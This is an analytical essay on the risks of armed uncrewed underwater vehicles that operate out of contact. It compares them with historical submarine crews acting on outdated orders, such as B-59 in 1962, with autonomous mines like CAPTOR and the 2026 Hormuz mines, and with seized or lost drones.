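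Long missions are also slow to test. Suppose a navy runs ten three-month missions and none ends in a serious failure. The missions would total two and a half years at sea and take six months even with all five Orcas running at once. The result would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26 percent per mission, at the 95 percent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). To bring that limit down to 5 percent, the navy would need 59 missions in a row with no serious failures and no software changes. In practice, engineers fix problems as they find them, so the later missions test a somewhat different vehicle.

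Navies can't establish how a vehicle will behave against an adversary just by giving it more time at sea. Past encounters with currents and fishing nets are a fair guide to future ones because these hazards don't adapt to the vehicle. An opponent can study how the vehicle responds and then create the conditions that trigger the response. Navies can have their own officers play the opponent, and good ones will find weaknesses. But these officers can only try methods they have thought of, and safety rules will stop them well short of what a hostile navy might do to an uncrewed vehicle.

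## How crewed submarines act on old orders

Navies had to deal with outdated orders long before they built uncrewed vehicles. Seawater cuts off a crewed submarine's communications too, so its captain may be following orders that headquarters has since changed, or would change if it could see what he sees. Navies rely on the captain to judge what headquarters would now want. The evidence on how well this works is historical, and much of it comes from a few alarming episodes that the people involved described decades later.

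### Commanding a boat that mostly listens

A shore station sends messages to its submarines on a timetable and repeats them, and each boat comes up to receive them when it can. If the messages carry numbers, a crew that receives 14 and 16 knows it has missed 15. The boat seldom answers. Johnston and Richardson, in *Unmanned, Unseen & Under the Sea*, argue that submarines near an adversary should not even acknowledge a message unless there is a military need. Both were US Navy officers, and Richardson commanded the submarine force. When a boat must transmit, they prefer that it release an expendable buoy to send the message.

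Between broadcasts the captain works from standing orders, which apply until somebody changes them, and from rules of engagement, which set out when he may use force. Johnston and Richardson add a statement of the commander's intent, which explains the purpose of an order. The uncrewed vehicle sent to follow submarines out of a bay had only the order. A captain who knew the order was meant to avoid a surprise during negotiations could reasonably drop back after hearing on the news that the talks had succeeded.

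Old orders can also be too cautious. In 1982, during the Falklands War, the British submarine HMS *Conqueror* trailed the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the exclusion zone Britain had declared around the islands. The captain's rules of engagement did not let him attack there. On 2 May the British government changed the rules, and *Conqueror* sank the cruiser, killing 323 people. An uncrewed vehicle under the same rules would have kept trailing the cruiser if it had been out of contact that day.

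Johnston and Richardson want captains to have as much freedom as possible, but they don't extend this to armed uncrewed vehicles. Like Landreth and Pfau, they assume a human will have to direct any use of weapons, and they add that this person needs some way to check the target. Armed vehicles will therefore need better communications than unarmed ones. In their fictional scenario, an officer ashore in Japan freezes a UUV in place so that a crewed submarine can fire safely through the same water, then releases it. That UUV is working near a crewed submarine, with relays between them. The US Navy was aiming at the time for 70 days of fully autonomous underwater operation.

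### What the crew of B-59 knew

The Soviet submarine B-59 came close to using a nuclear weapon during the Cuban Missile Crisis, while its officers were unsure whether war had begun. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, B-59 was one of four diesel boats that left the Kola Bay on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. They were originally sent to help set up a naval base at Mariel in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a blockade of the island, and the next day Soviet naval headquarters ordered the boats to take up positions in the Atlantic and reconnoitre.

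Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard B-59. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), he recalled that contact with headquarters was unreliable and that the crews followed events from bits of American public radio. They could tell that relations were tense, but they learned how close war had been only when they got home, where an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive." Another captain, quoted in the historian Sherwin's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, recalled that it was "like Moscow doesn't exist" because the radio link was completely jammed.

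The US Navy had orders to track the submarines and make them surface, but not to attack them. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the Navy did not know about the submarines' nuclear torpedoes, which were close to the Hiroshima bomb in explosive power. To avoid a misunderstanding, Washington sent Moscow a description of its signals on 24 October. American ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course. The captains later said that this message never reached them, the National Security Archive (2012) reports. Peace News, a campaign magazine, writes that B-59 received it before diving on 25 October, but the captains' interviews are better evidence. Even a crew that knew about the signal might not have recognised it. An American officer who took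 part in the hunt has acknowledged that the charges may have sounded very different from below.

The crews also had conflicting rules about their weapons. Arkhipov quotes written instructions that allowed them to use conventional weapons if the head of the navy ordered it or the submarine came under armed attack. The instructions for the nuclear torpedo were oral. Stricker, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other boats, on three cases in which an admiral had told the captains to use it: a hole in the hull below the waterline, a hole above it from gunfire after the boat surfaced, or an order from Moscow. According to Ketov, the admiral then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. Yet Burr and Blanton report that on B-130, another boat in the brigade, the officer in charge of the torpedo told his captain that nobody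 could arm it without permission from headquarters.

### The evening of 27 October

By 27 October American ships had surrounded B-59. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of the boat's radio-intercept team, gives the best-known account of what followed. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After about four hours of explosions, he ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to assemble it, shouting that war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. He then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, calmed down and brought the boat to the surface.

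In Ketov's account, the crisis came later, after B-59 had surfaced. In a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive summarises, he said that American aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow ladder down from the conning tower. Arkhipov was still up there and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

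In Arkhipov's own account, too, the danger came while the submarine was on the surface. He describes aircraft making twelve low passes and firing more than 300 cannon shells. The searchlights blinded Savitsky, so he could not give orders, and when he could see again it was clear that the shells were going past the boat. If Savitsky had dived on instinct, Arkhipov says, nobody below would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. Arkhipov does not mention a nuclear order or say that he helped prevent one.

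Both incidents may have happened. According to *Peace News*'s summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's account, two other men aboard, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, said that Savitsky gave the order under water, withdrew it, surfaced, and gave it again when the aircraft opened fire. Leonenko recalled that an American destroyer was flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, and that Arkhipov read the message and shouted down to stop the preparations. In Ketov's account, by contrast, no preparations had begun.

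None of these witnesses is ideal. Ketov was on a different submarine. Orlov and Leonenko were aboard but not on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but he gave his speech partly to defend the Soviet navy against a newspaper story that he considered a smear. The draft report that the brigade's commanders prepared in December 1962 omits the incident. In 2002, Burr and Blanton called Orlov's account controversial and wrote that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov, one of those commanders, has since given his own version of it. Stricker attributes the famous outburst to a political officer called Valentin Grigorievich, which is Savitsky's first name and patronymic. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo at least once, but nobody can be sure of his words.

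There is only weak evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that Savitsky, Arkhipov and Maslennikov all had to agree before the torpedo could be fired, and that Arkhipov cast the only vote against. *Peace News* repeats the rule about three officers, but Orlov writes only that Savitsky consulted the other two, and the instructions that Ketov remembered were addressed to the captains. Arkhipov's seniority and good sense still clearly mattered. Stricker reports that one officer slept beside each torpedo and held the only keys for loading it, which gave that officer a practical veto whatever the formal rule was.

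An uncrewed vehicle in B-59's place, programmed with the oral instructions, would not have fired, because its hull was intact and Moscow had sent no order. The danger on B-59 came from an exhausted captain who was ready to go beyond his instructions, and it passed because another officer read the situation better. But if a practice charge had accidentally cracked a weak seam in the hull, the uncrewed vehicle would have fired a nuclear weapon in response, with nobody aboard to object.

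### A patrol that outlasted the crisis

Burr and Blanton describe two more Soviet submarines that had orders to fight under certain conditions. B-75 went to the Atlantic with two nuclear torpedoes and orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapon if anyone attacked them. The Soviet navy recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade, and it was home by 10 November.

The crew of B-88 was to attack the American naval base at Pearl Harbor if war broke out. The submarine set out from Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, on 28 October. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba that day, but the submarine still reached Hawaii 13 days later and patrolled there. On 14 November headquarters ordered it home, then cancelled that order within hours. Burr and Blanton read this as a sign that Moscow did not think the crisis was over, so the navy may have wanted B-88 near Hawaii.

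Both recalls evidently got through, and neither boat attacked anyone. B-88's case still shows how much judgment a conditional order requires of a crew. Its captain needed some way to learn whether war had begun, and silence from Moscow could have meant peace, a broken radio or the destruction of the transmitter. If he had also heard explosions, as B-59's crew did, he would have had to decide which explanation was right. On 14 November he received two contradictory orders. If he had missed the second, he would have gone home believing that he was following his current orders.

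### The last U-boat attack

On 4 May 1945 the German navy ordered its submarines to return to base. U-2336, under Emil Klusmeier, had left the Norwegian port of Larvik three days earlier, according to the patrol dates in *Emil Klusmeier*. At about 11 p.m. on 7 May it attacked a convoy off the east coast of Scotland and sank two merchant ships, *Avondale Park* and *Sneland I*, killing nine men. The same day, the submarine U-1023 sank a Norwegian minesweeper in the English Channel, killing 22.

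Klusmeier later said that he never received the order. Scottish Shipwrecks describes it as unclear whether this was true or he ignored the order because it was his first and last chance at a successful attack. Minnehallen's *DS Sneland I*, a memorial page for the Norwegian ship, also leaves the question open. His claim is weak evidence, since a captain who had disobeyed would have had good reason to say the same.

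A crew hiding from aircraft and escorts might miss several broadcasts. The U-boat Archive reproduces the translated log of another German submarine off Scotland, which went down to 30 metres at 20:00 one evening. The log doesn't mention its radio routine until 23:20, when the boat was back at periscope depth.

If Klusmeier told the truth, he was acting on orders that had been out of date for three days. A wiser captain with the same information might have fired too, and an uncrewed vehicle would have done no better. If he lied, the recall reached him and he chose to disobey it, so a vehicle programmed to obey a recall would have saved nine lives.

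The defenders also relied on the new order, assuming that every German submarine crew knew about it. According to Scottish Shipwrecks, detection cables on the seabed picked up U-2336 as it approached, but the people ashore ignored the warning because Germany had signed the surrender and the ceasefire was hours away.

### How a crew launches nuclear missiles

A launch order to a submarine armed with nuclear missiles has to include a code, which officers aboard compare with one they keep under lock. This check, called authentication, shows that the message came from somebody who holds the right codes. Several people then have to act together, so no single officer, including the captain, can complete a launch. Some weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming them without a further code from outside.

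Authentication protects against forged orders, and requiring several people to take part protects against one officer acting alone. A coded lock can restrain a whole crew that has lost contact and believes war has begun, provided the crew doesn't hold the code. But a genuine order still passes authentication after the government changes its mind, so authentication can't show the crew that an order is current unless the message also carries an expiry time. Orders to stop need authentication too, or an enemy could send false ones.

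Governments work hard to ensure that a launch order gets through. In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Rear Admiral John Gower describes a British system with several transmission routes, fall-back equipment and dedicated encryption, so that the prime minister can always reach the missile submarines. In another report for the institute, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state delegates at some point, and that "the question is when". By delegating, he means giving up physical control of the ability to use the weapons, whoever has formal authority. If a submarine's crew can launch without a code from outside, the state has delegated by the time the boat leaves port.

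Each new British prime minister also writes orders to the commander of each missile submarine for use if an attack has destroyed the government. Each submarine carries its copy, known as a letter of last resort, in a safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread, so the public doesn't know what any of them said.

Such a letter is written in advance and might be years old when the commander opens it, and he couldn't ask its author what it meant. He would first have to decide whether London had been destroyed or his radio had merely failed. This is a harder version of the judgement that B-88's captain faced. No commander has ever had to open one in earnest, so the letters provide no evidence about what a crew would do.

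Software could take over some of these checks. It can verify a code faster than a tired officer and reject every order that has expired. The rule that several people must act is harder to replace, because it works only if one of them might refuse, and two copies of the same program given the same data will nearly always agree.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

The table sets out the main differences for a submarine and an uncrewed vehicle that are both out of contact.

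| | Crewed submarine | Uncrewed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous orders | Officers can ask themselves what the commander wanted, but may guess wrongly | Software applies the interpretation that its makers gave it or that it learned in training |
| A changed situation | The crew can use news, radio traffic and the behaviour of other ships | The vehicle responds only to changes that its sensors and software can recognise |
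| Refusal | Several people can object or delay, including to a recall | Only conditions that somebody set beforehand can stop it |
| Repair | The crew can fix many faults | The vehicle can only switch to backup equipment |
| Fatigue and fear | Both can distort judgement | Neither applies, though weak batteries and failing sensors can cause errors |
| Custody of weapons | People aboard guard them | An adversary who captures the vehicle also gets its weapons |
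| Lives at risk | The crew has strong reasons to defend itself | The owner can forbid self-defence and accept the loss |
| Accountability | A court can question the captain, who may lie or be dead | A log may show what the vehicle received and did, if somebody recovers it |

Crews have an advantage in noticing change because they can use information that nobody planned for them to have. Ketov recalled that the Soviet crews were suspicious when they first heard American ships transmitting without encryption. They compared the transmissions with public radio and messages from home, and gradually decided that the American messages were reliable. An uncrewed vehicle could also pick up news broadcasts, and a language model aboard could read a transcript, but the vehicle's owner would have to decide how far to trust a source that an enemy could fake.

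A crew's ability to make repairs is a smaller advantage than it seems. Orlov and Arkhipov both describe crews struggling with blocked coolers, failed seals and broken compressors in heat the boats were not designed for. B-130 had a full crew, but a tugboat still had to tow it home, which took three weeks. The crew's need for air, water and bearable temperatures also made B-59's position worse. Its batteries would have forced it to surface anyway, but on an uncrewed vehicle no men would have been fainting at their posts while somebody decided what to do.

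The evidence on fatigue is less dramatic. The review *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* attributes poor sleep aboard to lack of daylight and irregular watches, and cites a study in which about a third of submariners had disturbed sleep. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* reviews research linking watch schedules that don't fit a 24-hour day to lost sleep, lower mood and weaker vigilance. However, *Sleeping under the Ocean* found that a crew on a missile submarine kept its normal sleep patterns, though it measured sleep only on days 21 and 51 and so missed the hard first days. Some navies have improved their schedules, and the US Navy has replaced its 18-hour watch cycle with a 24-hour one. All this research concerns routine life aboard, so it can't show how the same people would interpret explosions outside the hull.

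The strongest argument for uncrewed vehicles may be that they have no lives aboard. Two of the three cases in Ketov's oral instructions concern damage to the submarine, because a navy can hardly forbid a captain to defend his crew. A navy can forbid an uncrewed vehicle to defend itself, and a vehicle under that rule could not have started a war for the reasons that Savitsky almost did. Its owner might lose an expensive machine, though, and owners may not want to adopt the rule for armed vehicles, since anyone could then disable them at no risk.

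A log could have settled whether U-2336 received the order of 4 May, which Klusmeier's word could not. But a log of what an autonomous submarine's software did would not establish who was responsible. The commander who chose the mission, the officer who set the contact interval and the company that wrote the program could each blame the others, whereas the captain of a crewed submarine is responsible even when he is wrong about the facts.

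### Are crews a safeguard?

Sherwin attributes the outcome on B-59 to luck. Arkhipov happened to be on that boat and not one of the other three, and Sherwin argues that without him the torpedo would have been fired and nuclear war would have followed. This is too confident. In Orlov's version Savitsky also controlled himself, and in Ketov's the blocked ladder gave Arkhipov time. The torpedo officer would still have had to carry out the order. Orlov thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate launch, because exhausted men were handling weapons in terrible conditions. But Sherwin is right that no procedure had put a calmer officer beside Savitsky in case he lost his temper.

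B-59 may also give a misleading picture of crews in general. It is well known because it came so close to catastrophe and because one man seemed to prevent it. Historians have little reason to write about a patrol on which a captain missed a message, followed his standing orders and came home. A navy would not want to publicise a captain who misread his orders if no harm followed, and the commanders of the 1962 brigade kept their own story quiet for almost 40 years. Any count based on famous cases will therefore miss both routine good judgement and hidden mistakes, and nobody knows which it misses more often.

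The brigade is a small sample, but its boats were not chosen individually for being famous. American forces tracked three of its four submarines until they surfaced, and none of the three fired. If the captains decided independently, the chance of firing in each encounter could still have been as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level (0.37³ is about 0.05). Nobody thinks the true figure was that high, but three encounters are too few to show that it was low. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes from interviews and Russian sources that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

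Crews in regular contact exceeded their orders too, so better radio would not have prevented all of these incidents. Sherwin, who served in an American anti-submarine squadron at the time, writes that the navy strictly prohibited firing live ammunition at a submarine and that nobody had authorised the hand grenades that some ships dropped. He suggests that the aircraft's crew had either missed the prohibition or got carried away after a two-day chase. On the same day, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's permission.

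Even so, crews differ in ways that machines of the same type do not. When American ships dropped charges on B-130, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, also ordered his men to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one. According to Burr and Blanton, he did so to impress the political officer, then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it "because we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky, under similar pressure, seems to have been serious about using his. Four vehicles running the same software would probably have reacted alike to the same explosions, so if the software had mistaken a signal for an attack, all four could have fired.

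## What mines, lost drones and other unattended systems have done

Navies have left mines to act alone at sea for more than a century. A moored mine stays where it was laid and explodes when a ship touches it or comes close enough to set off its sensors. Nobody chooses the ship at that moment, which is partly why states agreed to limits on some mines as early as 1907. The U.S. Navy credits its mining of Japanese waters in the Second World War with sinking 650 ships. An ordinary mine has no contact interval, because nobody can send it an order once it is in the water.

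Mobile vehicles have a much shorter history of acting alone. Most of the public cases involve unarmed drones that somebody found or seized.

### The Mark 60 CAPTOR

The mine most like an armed UUV was the Mark 60 CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo"), the US Navy's standard anti-submarine mine during the Cold War. According to Military Periscope, a weapons database, it was a container that held a Mark 46 torpedo, an anchor and a "threat analyzer" with a library of acoustic signatures. Aircraft or submarines laid these mines as barriers in deep water. Each container released its anchor, floated upright at a preset depth and listened for submarines.

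When a vessel came near, the mine's computer worked out from its sound whether it was a ship or a submarine. If it was an enemy submarine, the mine released the torpedo, which followed the sound to the hull. According to the VP-4 Association, a group connected with a US Navy patrol squadron, the mine attacked only submerged targets.

*Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974), a US Navy patent, describes a similar design that adds a check before the attack. After the mine hears a possible target, it sends out a sound pulse to classify it, and only then releases the torpedo. The echo provides more information about the target, but the pulse may also warn the submarine's crew.

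UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) points out that nobody updated CAPTOR's target signatures after laying it, and that no human was involved at the moment of attack. A vessel's sound changes as its parts wear or when a shipyard refits it. Suppose a navy lays a barrier of these mines in January against two hostile states. One makes peace in March, and the other refits its submarines. In April the mines will still attack the submarines of the state that made peace, and may not attack those of the state still at war.

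Despite this, CAPTOR drew little objection. UNIDIR asks whether the mine's limited mobility was one of the reasons but does not answer. Other explanations seem at least as likely. Almost every submerged submarine is a warship, so the mine posed little danger to civilians. Officers and lawyers could treat it as one more kind of mine, and it entered service decades before diplomats began debating autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to have reported a CAPTOR attack on a real submarine either, so no sinking prompted a debate about it.

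The US Navy has since retired CAPTOR but wants a successor. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* reports that the successor, Hammerhead, will attack submarines in deep water with the newer Mark 54 torpedo.

### Is staying in one place a safeguard?

If a weapon can't move far, that is a fairly good reason to worry less about where it will do harm. The owner of a moored mine can keep its own submarines away from the mine, tell other governments where it is, and send someone to collect it.

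A mine's fixed position also keeps the dangerous area small. Suppose a mine and an armed UUV can each detect a submarine 1 kilometre away. The mine covers about 3 square kilometres. At 3 knots, the UUV searches a strip 2 kilometres wide and 5.6 kilometres long every hour. Over 72 hours out of contact, it covers about 800 square kilometres, some 250 times as much as the mine. If its orders are out of date, it could carry them out anywhere in that larger area.

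Although a moored mine stays in one place, it can be worse than a vehicle because it may remain dangerous after the war has ended, whereas a UUV runs low on energy after some weeks or months and has to return. Anchoring a weapon also doesn't help it distinguish one submarine from another. Other navies can avoid a minefield only if they know where it is, and a state at war has good reasons not to tell them.

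Some mines also travel to their positions under their own power. The U.S. Navy still has one, the Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, which is built from a torpedo body and designed to mine shallow hostile waters secretly. Once in position, it waits like any other mine.

### Mines that outlasted a ceasefire

Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz are the closest recent case to a weapon that its owner could not recall. The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and in March Iran used small boats to mine the strait. On 7 April President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. Reopening the strait was a central American demand. Unnamed US officials said Iran could not find all of its mines, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Iran unable to find all mines it laid in Strait of Hormuz* (News, 2026). The crews may never have recorded where they put some of them,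 and others may have drifted.

The United States was about to negotiate with Iran, and it suited these officials to make the Iranians look careless. Iran itself was vaguer, promising to reopen the strait with "due consideration of technical limitations", according to the Indian Express' *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz*. The officials took this to mean the mines, which they thought neither side could clear quickly.

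If the officials were right, anchoring the mines was a much weaker safeguard in practice than in theory. An owner can warn ships away from a moored mine only if someone recorded its position and the mooring held. Iran's government had agreed to stop fighting, but it could neither switch the mines off nor tell anyone where they all were.

Governments then disputed who should clear the mines. In late June Iran's deputy foreign minister rejected a French offer to clear the strait with allies and insisted that only Iran would do it, according to *Only Iran can demine Hormuz Strait under MoU with US* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* reports that American divers were secretly clearing mines there.

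By late August, US forces had located more than 200 objects that looked like mines in the Strait of Hormuz, but only 11 were mines. These figures are third-hand, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026), which cites an Axios report based on US officials. If the figures are right, searchers had to examine about 18 objects for every mine. Merchant ships largely avoided the strait meanwhile, although Iran's missile and drone attacks also gave them reason to.

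### A glider taken in front of its owners

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. The survey ship USNS *Bowditch*, which has a civilian crew, was collecting two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines, and had recovered one when the Chinese ship took the other. According to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, the Chinese crew launched a small boat to pick it up.

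According to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016), a Reuters report, the *Bowditch* was only 500 yards away. Its crew radioed to demand the glider back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call and sailed off, saying only that their ship was "returning to normal operations".

The glider, which cost about $150,000, had worked as intended. It had just finished a pre-programmed survey route, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). It measured the salinity, temperature and clarity of the water, data that help a navy interpret its sonar.

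The Chinese defence ministry gave a different account, reported in China Daily's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), in which a naval lifeboat found an unidentified device and the navy acted to protect passing ships. This is hard to reconcile with American officials' statements that the glider was marked in English as US property and that the *Bowditch* crew asked for it by radio. China Daily's report also places the capture in Chinese waters, while Washington called them international. NextShark's *China Promises to Return Confiscated American Drone, Tells U.S. to Chill Out* notes that the spot lies outside even the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims on its maps.

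The United States formally protested. Mira Rapp-Hooper, an American security analyst, called the seizure "highly escalatory" if the reports were accurate, and President-elect Trump accused China of theft on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reports that China promised within two days to return the glider, while its defence ministry complained of American "hyping up". Wei and Shi, journalists at the South China Morning Post, wrote that each country accused the other of raising tensions. On 19 December a Chinese warship handed the glider to the destroyer USS *Mustin*, near where it had been seized.

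The incident did raise tension, but only for four days and mostly in words. That offers limited reassurance, because the crew of the *Bowditch* were there to see what happened. If the glider had been 500 miles from its mother ship, its operators would have noticed only a missed contact, which a flooded hull would also have caused, and there might have been no quarrel at all. If an armed vehicle had disappeared this way during a crisis, Washington would have had to guess whether China had seized it or it had been lost in an accident.

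### Gliders that fishermen find

On 20 December 2020, fishermen found an unmarked glider near Selayar Island in South Sulawesi, Indonesia, and gave it to the police six days later. Wong's *Underwater gliders found in Indonesian Waters* identifies it from photographs as a Haiyi, or Sea Wing, a glider developed by a Chinese state research institute. It was about 2.25 metres long and weighed 175 kilograms. It was the third of its kind found in Indonesian waters in two years.

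Indonesia reacted mildly. Its navy chief gave investigators a month to find out where the glider came from, and a defence ministry spokesman asked people not to jump to conclusions, according to Radio Free Asia's *Indonesian Navy Probes 'Sea Glider' Drone Found in National Waters*. A member of parliament took the find as a sign that foreigners could easily penetrate Indonesia's waters. An Indonesian military analyst replied, in effect, that knowing who built a glider does not show who was using it.

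The place where a glider turns up is weak evidence too. If its equipment fails, a half-knot current can carry it 360 nautical miles in a month, so it may have drifted across a border after its mission ended. But its operators might also have deliberately sent it into the same waters while it was still working. The data in its memory could show which happened, but the government that holds the glider may be unable to read the data or unwilling to publish what it learns.

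In 2026 an Indonesian fisherman found another similar device, shaped like a torpedo, near the Lombok Strait. Antena 3's *Un pescar din Indonezia a prins o captură surprinzătoare* gives its length as 3.7 metres. Dagens' *Fisherman finds suspected Chinese underwater drone* reports that it had Chinese markings and an instrument for measuring currents, and that a bomb squad found no explosives.

None of these finds set off a confrontation like the one in 2016. The Indonesian navy had the device, nobody was demanding it back, and the navy did not rush to say whose it was. China takes foreign devices in its own waters more seriously. *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China’s Expanding Intelligence Gathering*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the government may pay a fishing crew a life-changing reward for finding one. A navy that sends a UUV towards the Chinese coast should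 therefore expect fishermen to be looking for it.

### A lost aircraft and a stranded boat

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that had come down largely intact on Iranian territory. Iran claimed its forces had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

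Neither Iran nor the United States used force over the loss, although the aircraft was far more sensitive than a survey glider and had been in Iranian airspace. Relations were already bad because of Iran's nuclear programme, so it is hard to say how much the drone added. The two explanations for the loss matter more for vehicles that are out of contact. If the aircraft malfunctioned, it needed better engineering, but if an enemy redirected it, its owner had to worry about every other vehicle with the same navigation equipment. Iran had the wreck and the United States had records of the flight, and neither was going to publish everything it knew.

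A Ukrainian Magura V5, an uncrewed surface boat for attacking ships, was stranded in Russian-occupied Crimea in 2023. Ukraine and Russia were already at full-scale war, so its loss can't show how such an accident would affect a crisis in peacetime. Furgolle describes the Magura as remotely operated, so it is also a poor example of autonomy. The case still illustrates that an uncrewed craft has nobody aboard to guard its weapons.

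### Counting the attacks

*Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a UNIDIR report by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025), has the best public count of attacks by uncrewed craft. Using open sources from 2019 to 2024, they found 60 military programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed surface or underwater craft, and verified 43 attacks. There was one attack in 2019, none in 2020 and at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea, where Ukraine and Russia were at war, or the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking merchant ships.

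García García and colleagues discarded any attack they could not verify and don't claim that their list of programmes is complete, so the true number of attacks is probably higher. Closer reporting may explain part of the rise after 2022, but the Black Sea and Red Sea campaigns were large enough that most of the rise must be real.

The report describes its count as covering offensive action by armed craft, but later states that 74 percent of the incidents involved armed craft. If that percentage refers to the same 43 incidents, only 32 of them involved armed craft. In the others, the craft might have helped with the attack in some other way, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

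García García and colleagues sort the incidents by year, by surface or underwater craft and by whether a state was responsible, but not by type of control. We therefore can't tell from their count how many of the attacking craft had a person steering them. Remote steering was probably common, since Ukraine's Magura boats work that way, so the 43 attacks can't be treated as 43 cases of a machine choosing a target.

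Nearly all of the attackers were surface craft. Many were small boats packed with explosives that detonate on impact, and these can stay in radio contact until they hit. Most recent development programmes are for underwater vehicles, and García García and colleagues think attacks may shift underwater too. The public knows least about these underwater vehicles, which will be the hardest to contact. For 53 percent of them, García García and colleagues could not determine whether they carry weapons or could carry them.

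### What the public record leaves out

Navies have used autonomous underwater vehicles in war since at least 2003, when, according to UNIDIR, they helped deal with mines in the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. There must have been many uneventful missions since then, but no navy publishes a full list, so nobody can calculate a loss rate from the known losses. Whether losing three Chinese gliders in two years is a poor record, for example, depends on whether the fleet has ten gliders or a thousand.

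The losses that become public are also unrepresentative. Fishermen find vehicles that float or drift into shallow water, but vehicles that fail in the deep ocean disappear. The owner has little reason to announce a loss, and a rival that recovers the vehicle may prefer to study it quietly. The 2016 seizure became a public dispute largely because an American crew was watching.

Armed craft are especially easy to keep secret. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms asks governments to report their trade in major weapons each year, but García García and colleagues found that armed uncrewed craft generally fall outside its category for warships. These craft are well under 500 tonnes, and most cannot launch a missile or torpedo with a range of at least 25 kilometres.

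Even together, the cases also don't test an armed, mobile vehicle acting alone. CAPTOR chose its targets without a human but stayed at anchor. The gliders travelled alone but had no weapons, and a person probably steered many of the explosive boats. A state that returns a survey glider after four days might behave very differently if it found a torpedo inside. War games and surveys offer more direct evidence on that question than these incidents.

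Very few armed uncrewed vehicles are publicly known to have spent weeks at sea without contact. None has started a war, but there have been very few chances for that to happen.

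## Arguments about stability when armed vehicles cannot be recalled

Because there are so few cases to study, arguments about whether armed vehicles out of contact make war more likely rest on reasoning about how governments and commanders behave. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviews the parallel debate about AI and nuclear forces and finds logical arguments on both sides and no evidence that could settle it. The same is true of the debate about vehicles carrying torpedoes or mines.

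Horowitz calls a situation strategically stable if war would start only because somebody decided to start it. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote a Cold War American definition that calls a weapon destabilising if it adds a significant incentive to attack in a crisis, particularly before leaders have had time to gather information. A vehicle that nobody can recall could be destabilising by either definition, because it might start a fight that neither government chose or tempt one of them to attack early.

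### Orders that outlive the situation

The most basic argument against these vehicles is that they will spend some of their time carrying out orders their commanders would no longer give. A commander writes orders for the situation at the last contact, but situations change, and the vehicle can't learn of a change until the next contact. If it is armed, it may attack somebody in the meantime. Hardly anyone would dispute this, so the useful question is how much of its time a vehicle spends following outdated orders.

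A simple model with invented figures illustrates how often orders go out of date between contacts. Suppose that events that would make the commander rewrite the orders occur at random at an average rate λ, and that the contact interval is T. The chance of at least one such event before the next contact is 1 − e^(−λT). On average, the vehicle spends a share 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) of its time on outdated orders. The results below assume one such event every ten days on average.

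| Contact interval | Chance of a change before the next contact | Share of time on outdated orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 5% |
| 3 days | 26% | 14% |
| 7 days | 50% | 28% |
| 14 days | 75% | 46% |

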